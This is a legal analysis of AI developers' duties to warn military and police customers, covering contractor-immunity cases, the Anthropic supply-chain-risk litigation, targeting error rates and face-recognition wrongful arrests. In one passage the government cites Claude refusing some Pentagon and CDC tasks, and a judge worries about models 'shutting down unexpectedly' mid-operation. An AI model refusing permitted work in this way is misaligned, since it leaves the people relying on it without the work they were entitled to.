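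Fluor's contract made it responsible for supervising its workers and subcontractors. Base rules required it to escort Nayeb everywhere except at his work site and to keep him in "constant view". The Army later found that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for him. Nayeb had checked out tools that he didn't need for his job and used them to build a bomb on the base. On Veterans Day in 2016, he went undetected for nearly an hour after his shift and walked towards a five-kilometre race. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off his explosive vest. The attack killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, whose skull fracture and brain injuries left him permanently disabled.

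Hencely sued Fluor under South Carolina law for negligence in supervising Nayeb, keeping him employed and letting him have the tools. The Fourth Circuit applied the rule from *Saleh* and held that federal law preempted the suit even if Fluor had disobeyed the military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide whether to extend *Boyle*, which drew on the discretionary-function exception, to federal interests that arise from the combatant-activities exception.

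On April 22, 2026, the Court voted six to three not to extend *Boyle* that far. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that no statute or constitutional provision expressly preempts such a suit, and that the combatant-activities exception itself doesn't apply to contractors. *Boyle* protects a contractor only when the government directed it to do what the plaintiff is suing over. Thomas compared Fluor's contract to the air conditioner contract in *Boyle*. The military had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but according to Hencely it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised or let him take unnecessary tools. Fluor could therefore have obeyed both the military and South Carolina law.

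Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution implicitly bars such suits because it gives the federal government the power to wage war. Thomas answered by citing old cases, including one from 1804 in which the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship. The captain was following orders, but those orders exceeded the president's statutory authority. Thomas added that the Defense Department had told contractors in 2008 not to expect immunity for their own actions. The ruling revived Hencely's suit without deciding whether Fluor was negligent.

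Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. He argued that the Constitution makes war an exclusively federal matter, so state tort law can't substantially interfere with it. Fluor planned to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, so a jury might have to judge a policy that traded security at Bagram for the goodwill of Afghans. Because the United States is immune, Fluor might have to pay compensation for the military's mistakes as well as its own. The trial court might also have to apply Afghan law as it stood in 2016, since many courts use the law of the place where the injury happened.

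According to Miller & Chevalier's *Supreme Court Further Exposes Military Contractors to State Tort Liability*, the decision weakens defences on which contractors have long relied. Morrison Foerster's *No Orders, No Preemption* (2026) says the Court replaced a categorical rule with a "conduct-specific inquiry". Contractors can no longer rely on *Saleh* for conduct that the military neither ordered nor authorised. They may still have some protection in combat. Thomas quoted a Second Circuit test under which state law is preempted only if the challenged action "can reasonably be considered the military's own conduct or decision" and conflicts with state law.

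*Hencely* doesn't mention *Koohi*, so *Koohi*'s status is uncertain. The Navy clearly made its own decision to fire on Flight 655, which favours the companies. But *Koohi* treated any duty of care towards people under fire as inconsistent with combat, and the Supreme Court rejected similar reasoning when the Fourth Circuit used it. The van driver's relatives could now argue that although the army decided to strike, the developer alone decided to withhold its test results from the army. *Hencely* strengthens that argument, but a court could still hold that nobody owes a duty of care to people the military targets.

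### *Yearsley*, political questions and state secrets

A related defence comes from *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940). A company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government had washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that a contractor isn't liable for carrying out the government's will if the government validly authorised the work and had the power to do so. Fluor couldn't use this defence because Hencely alleged that Fluor had exceeded its authority. An "any lawful use" clause wouldn't give the developer a *Yearsley* defence either, because it lets the army use the model for targeting but doesn't require the developer to withhold test results.

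Courts also refuse to decide "political questions", which are those that the Constitution leaves to Congress or the president, or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. The Ninth Circuit declined to dismiss *Koohi* on that ground. The Eleventh Circuit did apply the doctrine in *Carmichael v. Kellogg, Brown & Root* (2009), a suit over a contractor's truck that overturned in a military convoy in Iraq. It did so because it couldn't judge the driving without judging the Army's choice of route and speed. A suit over a drone strike could raise the same problem if the developer argued that the army had flown the drone when it was too dark.

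The government can also withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. This state-secrets privilege belongs to the government, but contractors can benefit from it. After two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* in 1987, sailors' families sued, claiming that the ship's Phalanx anti-missile system was defective. In *Bareford v. General Dynamics* (1992), the Fifth Circuit dismissed their suit because a trial would have risked exposing secrets about the system. The army would probably want to keep its system's nighttime error rates secret too, even if the developer did not object to publishing the model's own figures.

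### Would liability distort military decisions?

Contractors argue that state tort law interferes with military decisions even when nobody sues the military. *Boyle* dealt with the effect on prices and designs. Retired senior officers also argued, in a brief that Alito quoted, that a contractor in a war zone would have to weigh commanders' needs against "what a judge or jury might say years after the fact". An engineer supporting a system in the field might refuse an urgent request for fear of a lawsuit. Alito also expected lawyers to demand sensitive documents and to question officers who have more pressing duties.

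These objections are serious when applied to letting a jury decide how cautious a targeting system should be, but much weaker against a duty to tell the army about a known error rate. The army can read the figure and fly at night anyway, so the duty leaves every military decision with the army and gives it better information. Scalia made the same point in explaining the disclosure condition, which he added so that the defence wouldn't cut officials off from information they needed.

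Warnings to other people are harder to justify. A public notice that a targeting system fails in the dark would help an enemy decide when to move. A state rule requiring a notice on every dark image could conflict with the army's judgment about how much information to show operators. Once the army has the facts and has decided whom else to warn, the contractor has a good case for immunity from claims that it should have warned others itself.

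Proving causation raises a problem that *Hencely* didn't have to resolve. The driver's relatives would need to show that the army would have acted differently if it had known about the dark images. They might want to ask its commanders how they chose the target and how far they trusted the label. Thomas stressed that, according to the Fourth Circuit, Hencely's claims didn't require a court to evaluate whether military judgments were reasonable. The relatives could argue that they are asking only what the army would have done, not whether it acted reasonably. But if the developer blames the army for the strike, the court may have to evaluate the army's judgment anyway.

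### Would a commercial model meet the conditions?

No court appears to have applied *Boyle* to an AI model. The table shows how *Boyle*'s conditions, as the Sixth Circuit adapted them to warnings, would apply to three ways the army might have bought the model in the example.

| How the army bought the model | Did the government make the decision? | Did the developer deliver what the government approved? | Did the developer disclose the danger? | Likely result |
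|---|---|---|---|---|
| By name, from the developer's standard list | No: this resembles an order for stock helicopters | The army got the standard model, but it had approved no particular specifications or warnings | No: the army saw only the 94% figure | No defence |
| With a contract that required 90% accuracy on dark images | Only about the result, as with the air conditioner | No: the model is right on 70% of dark images | No | No defence |
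| As a fixed version, after reviewing its error rates and deciding what to tell operators | Yes | Yes, if the developer doesn't change the version or depart from the approved warnings | Yes, for the dangers in the error table | A good defence, though the Ninth Circuit might still treat the model as a commercial product |

An accuracy figure is the most obvious specification for a model, but it is a weak basis for the defence because, as with the air conditioner's cooling capacity, the government has asked for a result and left the method to the developer. A specification would be more precise if the army approved the training data, the minimum confidence the system needs to label anything, or a particular version of the model with its measured weaknesses.

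An AI model that is right only some of the time can still conform to a specification. If the contract allows 10 errors per 100 dark images, a single wrong label doesn't breach it. But the error rate is hard to check. In a test on 200 dark images, a model that is right 70% of the time would make about 60 errors, far more than the 20 expected under the contract. A model that is right 88% of the time would make about 24, which a model that met the 90% standard could easily make by chance. The army would need well over a thousand images to reliably distinguish an 88% model from a 90% one.

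Physical equipment can also fail to conform because one unit was made incorrectly. The Fifth Circuit reversed a judgment for the manufacturer on such a claim in *Bailey v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1993), a suit over a death involving one of the company's aircraft. Copies of a model are normally identical, so a wrong answer usually reflects the design and not a bad copy. But if the developer replaces the model on its servers after the army has approved it, the army is using something it never reviewed. Government acceptance can cure a mismatch. In *Tate* (1998), the Sixth Circuit reasoned that the Army had used its own discretion when it accepted a manual that allegedly fell short of a military standard. The developer would therefore need the army to review the update too.

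A system card could satisfy the disclosure condition if, like Boeing's Hazard Analysis, it described the specific danger and reached the right officials. It would have to give the dark-image error rate, and the developer would have to send it to officials working on the system. A card that reported only the 94% figure would disclose nothing about the danger. A complete card on a public website might be enough, since the army could have found it, but the Sixth Circuit required the contractor to communicate the danger in a reasonably effective way, and Boeing had given its analysis to the Army officials developing the helicopter. The message needn't be a formal document. Anthropic, for instance, told the Pentagon in 2026 that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though a general statement like that discloses less than an error rate.

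Boeing knew that the helicopter would carry heavy loads, so it could describe what would happen if the hooks failed. The developer in the example had heard only that the model was for "image analysis", so it couldn't have listed a mistaken strike as a hazard. It could still have sent the result for dark images to the army's engineers, who knew that the drones would fly at night.

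## What would a developer have to tell the military about a model used for targeting?

In early 2026 Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude was unfit for two military uses, and refused to sell it for either. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, responded by excluding the company from its supply chain. Two courts have since reviewed the exclusion and reached opposite results. Neither decided whether a developer owes the military a warning, but the court record shows what warning Anthropic gave and how the department reacted.

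### What Anthropic told the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), lethal autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying something as a military target, deciding that it met the criteria for an attack, and launching the weapon.

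In fall 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, in a memorandum on AI strategy, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Department contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that, based on its training and testing, Anthropic did not believe Claude was safe for either use. He said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also warned that if the Department used Claude for mass surveillance, the model might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible. On January 15 Amodei added that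 these limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" rather than a wish to second-guess military operations.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Department's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Amodei publicly refused the day before the deadline, saying that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do".

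On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and the Department then gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By September the Department was close to moving all its classified AI work to other suppliers (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

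### Two courts, two results

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One statute covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that Anthropic didn't fit that definition. She also held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Department remained free to choose another supplier.

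The other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has broader wording and covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Anthropic's good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

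Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the statute did not cover Anthropic. In her view, Congress was worried about "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means" (quoted in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, a 2026 critique of the ruling by CCIA, a technology trade association). Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending when Morse (2026) wrote *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* on November 20. He expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

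The two courts can both be right about the statutes, because the statutes are worded differently, but they disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the punishment. Katsas agreed that the criticism was protected speech, but concluded that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, as an extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) shows.

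That disagreement matters less for a developer that only wants to warn. Lin treated Anthropic's explanations of its limits as protected speech. On Katsas's reasoning, a developer that sent the same emails and then signed the "any lawful use" clause would have refused nothing. So neither ruling endorses punishing a supplier just for reporting that its model is unreliable. But a competitor might infer from Hegseth's remark about vendors that had never raised concerns that the buyer prefers quiet suppliers. That would give it a commercial reason to say little, and the prospect of losing the government-contractor defence may be its main reason to warn.

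### Would those messages have been enough?

Suppose a developer had sent Amodei's emails, signed the clause, and then faced a suit over a strike that its model had launched by itself. The emails would help the developer a great deal, because in them it had told the officials negotiating the contract that the model wasn't reliable enough for that specific use. Under § 388, the developer could argue that it had no reason to think the Department was unaware of the danger.

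Warnings about weapons that act alone would help much less in a suit over the hypothetical army's system, which labels vehicles in drone footage and leaves the decision to strike to an officer. They don't cover an officer who acts on a wrong label, and they might even imply that this use is safe, when the experiments on automation bias suggest it isn't.

The emails may also have been too general. The court calls one of them detailed, but its summary doesn't include error rates or describe the conditions in which Claude does worse. An engineer who had read only the summary would know not to let Claude launch weapons, but wouldn't know whether it is less reliable at night. A developer also can't assume that officials already know such things because they distrust AI in general. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals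 Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason for caution, but an operator needs more specific information to act on.

A developer also has to know how the military is using its model, and the dispute gives developers a reason not to ask. Once Claude is running on the Department's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts or change the model, so it learns about a use only if someone mentions it. After one operation, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role, and Michael later cited the inquiry as a reason to distrust Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, press reports in the record connected the exchange with the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

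The D.C. Circuit majority thought the episode had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed. Lin found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or morality, and Amodei had told the Department that the company had no objection. If a developer can't ask how the military uses its model without seeming disloyal, it will often have only a vague idea of what to warn about.

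### Can a developer warn the army and sell anyway?

A developer can usually warn the military about a model's limits even if the contract allows "any lawful use." Section 388 requires reasonable care to inform the user, and such a clause doesn't stop the developer from attaching a table of error rates to the contract.

The developer might still face a claim under § 390 of the Second Restatement, which covers supplying a thing to someone who is likely to use it in an unreasonably dangerous way. The typical case is lending a car to a drunk driver. Section 390 might also cover supplying a model to an army that read the error rates and announced that it would rely on the model at night anyway. But a court would have to find that military decision unreasonable, which judges try hard to avoid.

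Anthropic went further than a warning by banning the two uses. Its policy is more informative than most because it describes them as uses "for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". But the ban reflects values as well as reliability because, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights.

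A ban on a use helps a developer argue in court that it never supplied the model for that use. The ban may do little to prevent the use, since Anthropic's restriction was only contractual and the company had no technical means of enforcing it.

A ban would most benefit people who never see the contract. A warning protects the family in the van only if the army acts on it, and an army that reads the warning and strikes anyway has kept its agreement. Under a ban, the army would have to break the contract or ask for an exception, and asking would give the developer another chance to explain the danger. The Department found having to ask intolerable. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Department would have to call the company in real time for an exception.

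### Who decides how to fight?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in the middle of operations. Commanders, unlike a software company, also answer to elected officials and to the law of war. According to WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the Pentagon saw no reason to let a supplier police those uses.

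Anthropic claimed that it understood how its models fail and shouldn't have to sell them for work they couldn't do, a narrower claim than Hegseth suggested. Amodei accepted that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. Sellers can normally turn down a sale, but Henderson warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

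The government's argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve each operation. It is weaker against a supplier that refuses a contract and leaves, and it hardly applies to a warning, because commanders can proceed despite it.

Katsas's main worry is a reason for fuller warnings. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The government pointed out that Claude had already refused some tasks for the Pentagon and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), according to Courthouse News. According to Lin, the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Whoever was at fault, a model that refuses to answer at a critical moment is unfit in much the same way as one that answers wrongly, so a military customer needs to know how often each happens.

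### Who could sue after a death?

Suppose the developer gave the army the model's error rates, the army used the model at night anyway, and a wrong label led to a death. The warning would be a good defense to most failure-to-warn claims. Plaintiffs would face different obstacles depending on who they were.

**An American service member's family** can't sue the government over injuries that arise from military service, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Feres v. United States* (1950). The family can sue a contractor, but that suit can fail too, as it did in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft* (1993). During the Gulf War, a Maverick missile from an American aircraft killed Marines in their vehicle. Relatives sued the manufacturer, alleging that a defect had sent the missile off course. A federal court in California dismissed the suit. It followed the reasoning about combat in *Koohi*, the airliner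 case, and also held that the claims raised political questions and that a trial would require state secrets.

*Hencely* has weakened the first of those grounds where the contractor made the choice at issue. It has not weakened the other two, but they may be less of an obstacle to a warning claim. The Marines' relatives had to prove how a secret missile had behaved in battle, while a family suing over a commercial model could start with the developer's own test file. In this example the file would show that the developer told the army, so the family would have to argue that the developer should also have made sure the operators knew.

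**An allied soldier's family** could argue, as the American family could not, that its army received the system's labels from the American army without ever seeing the error rates. The developer would reply that it didn't know about the sharing, or that it had reasonably left the matter to the American army. An American court might also dismiss the family's case in favour of a foreign court. In *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), a case about a plane crash in Scotland, the Supreme Court gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court and allowed the case to be dismissed in favour of a Scottish court.

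*Koohi* applies directly to **a foreign civilian's family**, which may look for a claim outside state tort law. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets foreigners sue in federal court over wrongs that violate international law. Three Iraqis whom the United States had held at Abu Ghraib used it to sue CACI, a contractor that supplied interrogators. In November 2024, a jury in Virginia found CACI liable in *Al Shimari v. CACI* and awarded them $42 million. CACI appealed.

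The verdict shows that a military contractor can lose such a case, but it offers little help to the family in the van. The Supreme Court has confined the statute to a few rules that nations define clearly and accept widely, such as the ban on torture. No rule of that kind requires a company to disclose its model's error rates. Striking civilians by mistake isn't in itself a war crime either. The family would need evidence of something much worse than a failure to disclose, such as evidence that the developer knowingly helped the army attack civilians.

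A warning can therefore leave the family with nobody to sue successfully, because the developer has told the army what it knew and the army is immune. Officers may still be held to account through military discipline and politics, and the government can choose to pay the family, but the family has no right to compensation. This is the best argument for wanting developers to do more than warn when a model is used for targeting, either by designing it more safely or by refusing to sell it.

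### What the Pentagon has to test

The Department's own rules require it to check its weapons. Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems and requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department must verify the hardware and software rigorously and test the system under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The system should do what commanders intend within the time and area they set, and otherwise stop or get an operator's input. Operators need training and controls they can readily understand. Many fully autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

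These duties strengthen a developer's argument that it was selling to an expert. The record in Anthropic's case also supports that argument, because the Department and outside cloud companies evaluated each new Claude model before using it, without Anthropic's supervision. But the hypothetical army's testers would still have less reason to look for problems if they had been given the 94% figure.

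The directive also may not cover systems like the invented army's. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Software that labels footage for an officer doesn't do that, so it wouldn't need the special approvals, and officials could dispute whether it is even part of a weapon system. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Because the directive is an internal policy, a bereaved family can't sue to enforce it, though they can cite it as evidence of what careful testing looks like.

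### A warning for the invented army

Suppose the army finally tells the developer that its system labels vehicles as military or civilian. The overall error rates are a poor guide to the danger, because most vehicles on most roads are civilian. The table assumes that 20 in every 1,000 vehicles are military, and that the model mislabels military and civilian vehicles at the same rate.

| Images | Military vehicles labelled "military" | Civilian vehicles labelled "military" | Share of "military" labels that are wrong |
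|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (30% errors) | 14 of 20 | 294 of 980 | 95% |
| Other (5% errors) | 19 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 72% |

An officer who had read only "wrong on 5 of every 100 images" might assume that a "military" label in daylight was 95% likely to be right. On these assumptions it is 28% likely. The real figures depend on the traffic, which the army knows, and on how often the model mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, which the developer has never measured separately. An adequate warning has to make both points. Assume also that none of the developer's test images came from a drone. The notice might then read:

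> This notice covers your current version of the model. We will send new figures before we supply any other version. In our tests, the model was wrong on 30% of dark images and about 5% of others. In a small trial, it was also wrong on 52 of 200 pictures of people from populations scarce in its training data. None of these images came from a drone. We have not measured how often the model labels a civilian vehicle as military, or how often it returns no label. Measure both on your own footage before you rely on it. Where most vehicles are civilian, most "military" labels may be wrong, even in daylight. The model is unfit to choose or confirm targets at night. At other times, do not strike because of a label unless independent evidence confirms it. A strike based on a wrong label can kill civilians or friendly troops. Give this notice to the system's operators, the commanders who rely on it,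 and any allied force that receives its labels.

The developer could write all of this without knowing where or when the drones will fly, and could send the notice privately to keep it from an enemy. Because the restrictions are advice and not contract terms, the notice could accompany an "any lawful use" clause. The army could still strike at night based on a label, but it would know that the label was probably wrong.

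## What would a developer have to tell agencies that use a model for surveillance?

Any useful warning has to go to the police, because the people they arrest because of a face-recognition match didn't choose the software, never saw its warnings and may never learn that anyone used it. Miami's police ran 2,500 face-recognition searches over four years, leading to at least 186 arrests, but the authorities told only 7% of the people concerned about the searches, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. Someone who doesn't know about a search can hardly sue over it.

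### Why an accuracy figure misleads

Suppose a police force buys a system that compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Its cameras scan 100,000 faces, 50 of which belong to people on the list. The system recognises 90% of the wanted people and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If officers stopped everyone it flagged, they would stop 45 wanted people and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 31% of the alerts would be right.

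This system makes about 105 mistakes on 100,000 faces, so the developer could truthfully call it 99.9% accurate. But a broken system that never flagged anyone would make 50 mistakes and be 99.95% accurate.

As with the army's vehicle labels, the share of correct alerts depends heavily on how rare the targets are:

| Wanted people among 100,000 faces | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
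|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | about 100 | 82% |
| 50 | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| 5 | 4 or 5 | about 100 | 4% |

The false-alert rate itself depends on the length of the watchlist and on how similar two faces must be to trigger an alert. A useful warning might read:

> In our tests on street footage, with 5,000 people on the watchlist and the standard alert setting, the system wrongly flagged 1 in every 1,000 people who were not on the list. If 50 of every 100,000 passers-by are on your list, about two alerts in three will be wrong. Dim light or a longer list can produce more false alerts. An alert alone is not enough reason to arrest anyone.

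Publicity about face recognition often leaves out the false alerts. In a 2024 test by the standards agency NIST, software from the Japanese company NEC missed only 0.15% of the people it should have found, which ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) described as identifying people correctly "99.85 percent of the time". At the same setting, 1 in every 1,000 searches for someone outside the database produced a false match. At those rates, the police system would find nearly all 50 wanted people but also raise about 100 false alerts, so only a third of its alerts would be right.

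The newest NIST results are better in some respects. Accuracy gaps between vendors were narrowing in August, according to Singal's *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (2026). The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. But demographic disparities persisted across the wider field in September's results for software that checks whether two photographs show the same person (Singal, 2026, *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*).

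Vendors advertise their rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in a border-identification test and cut its errors on the test by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. A police force can't tell from these results how the software would perform on its own street cameras. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) cautioned that its low error rates came from mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present.

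### Wrongful arrests

Most known wrongful arrests involving face recognition began with a different kind of search, in which police upload a picture of an unknown suspect and the software lists the most similar faces in a database. Without a minimum similarity score, it will list someone even when the suspect isn't in the database. A larger database also makes a close lookalike more likely.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police later arrested Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, and prosecutors eventually dropped the charge. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), the complaint by his lawyers, alleges that an officer photographed security footage off a computer screen. According to the complaint, a sergeant ran the poor-quality picture through FACES, a Florida police database with more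 than 38 million images, and reported "a 93% match on facial features", and the restaurant's manager, who had called the suspect a regular customer, then picked Dillon from a photo line-up.

The police appear to have misunderstood two things that a developer could have explained in a few sentences. A similarity score of 93% is the software's measure of how alike two images are, not a 93% chance that they show the same person. And a line-up can't independently confirm a match if the police build it around a face that the software selected because it resembles the suspect. According to the ACLU of Florida, witnesses picked the wrong person from such line-ups in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests.

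More cases have come to light in 2026, including that of Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, wrongly linked her to bank fraud. Fargo's former police chief admitted "investigative errors" and said officers shouldn't have used the tool, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Lipps says she lost her home and car because of the arrest. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss her suit.

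In November a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective behind his arrest for cheque fraud, which involved a face recognition match. Meredith held that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). But in 2025 a judge in Michigan dismissed Porcha Woodruff's case against a Detroit officer, although the judge found the arrest of Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, "troubling for many reasons" (Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025)).

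In an earlier Detroit case, officers arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false match and a line-up, and held him for about 30 hours. Under the city's 2024 settlement with him, officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up. Yu and Wessler report in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* that Indiana has passed a similar law. These rules address the line-up problem directly, but they bind the police and don't change the vendor's warnings.

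### What vendors had told the police

Police have often had some warning. Randal Quran Reid spent nearly a week in jail over a crime in Louisiana, a state he had never visited. The police there had used Clearview AI, whose software searches photographs collected from the internet. Their agency's contract with Clearview required officers to "conduct further research" to verify identities, but they relied on the match alone, according to Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer.

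A murder case in Cleveland shows how a warning can fail to reach the person who needs it. A police intelligence unit used Clearview's face recognition to search for a suspect and gave detectives a report of a match, which may well have been correct. According to Judge Calabrese (2025), in *State v. Tolbert*, the report included a disclaimer instructing them to treat results as "investigative leads" and verify them independently. The detective's request for a search warrant mentioned neither the disclaimer nor face recognition, and stated only that police had "received an identification" from the unit. The trial judge excluded the evidence, and the appeal court sent the case back for a ruling on whether the request was misleading. By April 2026 the state was appealing again.

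*Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) quotes further warnings from Clearview's website that "real world conditions" can reduce accuracy and that nobody should use its system as the only way to establish identity. But like Tesla's screen messages, "investigative leads" is mostly an instruction. The police don't learn from it how often a match from a dark photograph is wrong, or that a mistake could put an innocent person in jail.

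Wessler concludes that boilerplate warnings have failed and argues for strong bans on police use. The arrests support his first point, but they provide less evidence about warnings with specific error rates, because the known disclaimers don't include any. Even a good warning can be left out when one person passes a result to another. In Dillon's case, the sergeant allegedly sent the investigator the 93% figure without any caveat. A developer could reduce that risk by printing the warning on every result, leaving out the percentage, and making the software reject unusable photographs.

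### Can the person arrested sue the vendor?

Dillon sued a city, two sheriffs and two officers. Lipps sued Fargo and a detective, and Osorio sued a detective. None of them sued the company that made the software. National Law Review's *Government Users of Facial Recognition Software Sued by Plaintiff Alleging Wrongful Imprisonment* (2021) predicted that governments' immunity might lead plaintiffs to sue manufacturers instead. No wrongful-arrest claim against a face-recognition vendor appears to have succeeded.

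One obstacle is that § 388 covers only physical harm, and product liability law also centres on injury to people and property. Lipps lost her liberty, her home and her car, but none of these is a physical injury. A man whose wrist was broken by an officer during a mistaken arrest would have an easier case against the vendor.

Other claims don't fit much better. False imprisonment requires an intention to confine someone, which a vendor ordinarily lacks. Under Section 35 of the Second Restatement, carelessness isn't enough when the confinement is brief or harmless. Lipps could argue that six months in jail was neither, so ordinary negligence law should cover it, but no court appears to have accepted that argument against a software company. Most plaintiffs rely on the federal civil-rights statute, which doesn't require physical injury but applies to people exercising state power. A company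 that merely supplies software usually isn't doing that.

The vendor would also blame the officer, who ignored a disclaimer and perhaps an alibi. That argument became weaker once it was publicly known that officers treat matches as identifications. Courts generally don't excuse a defendant because of someone else's misconduct when the likelihood of that misconduct is what made the defendant's own conduct risky. A vendor that knows officers ignore its disclaimer therefore can't safely rely on it. The plaintiff would still have to show that a better warning would have made a difference, and an officer who disregarded an alibi might also have disregarded an error rate.

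The government-contractor defence should give the vendor little help, because *Boyle* rests on federal interests that a city police force doesn't have. State law may give a state's own contractors some protection. Even when federal agencies use a tool, *Boyle* doesn't always apply. The FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement can search FACES, for example, but a county sheriff's office runs it, so federal officials may never have approved its specifications.

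#### Privacy and consumer-protection claims

People who never dealt with a vendor have had more success with privacy law. DAIL's *ACLU v. Clearview AI, Inc* describes a case in which the plaintiffs relied on an Illinois statute that requires companies to get consent before collecting faceprints. Clearview settled in 2022 and agreed not to sell most private companies access to its database. The Vermont Attorney General's *Attorney General Clark Refiles Lawsuit Against Clearview AI* (2025) describes a similar claim under that state's consumer-protection law.

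These claims are about taking people's photographs, whether or not the software works. A system that identified everybody correctly would be a greater threat to privacy, so a warning of unfitness can't protect privacy in the same way, and the law has to limit the use itself.

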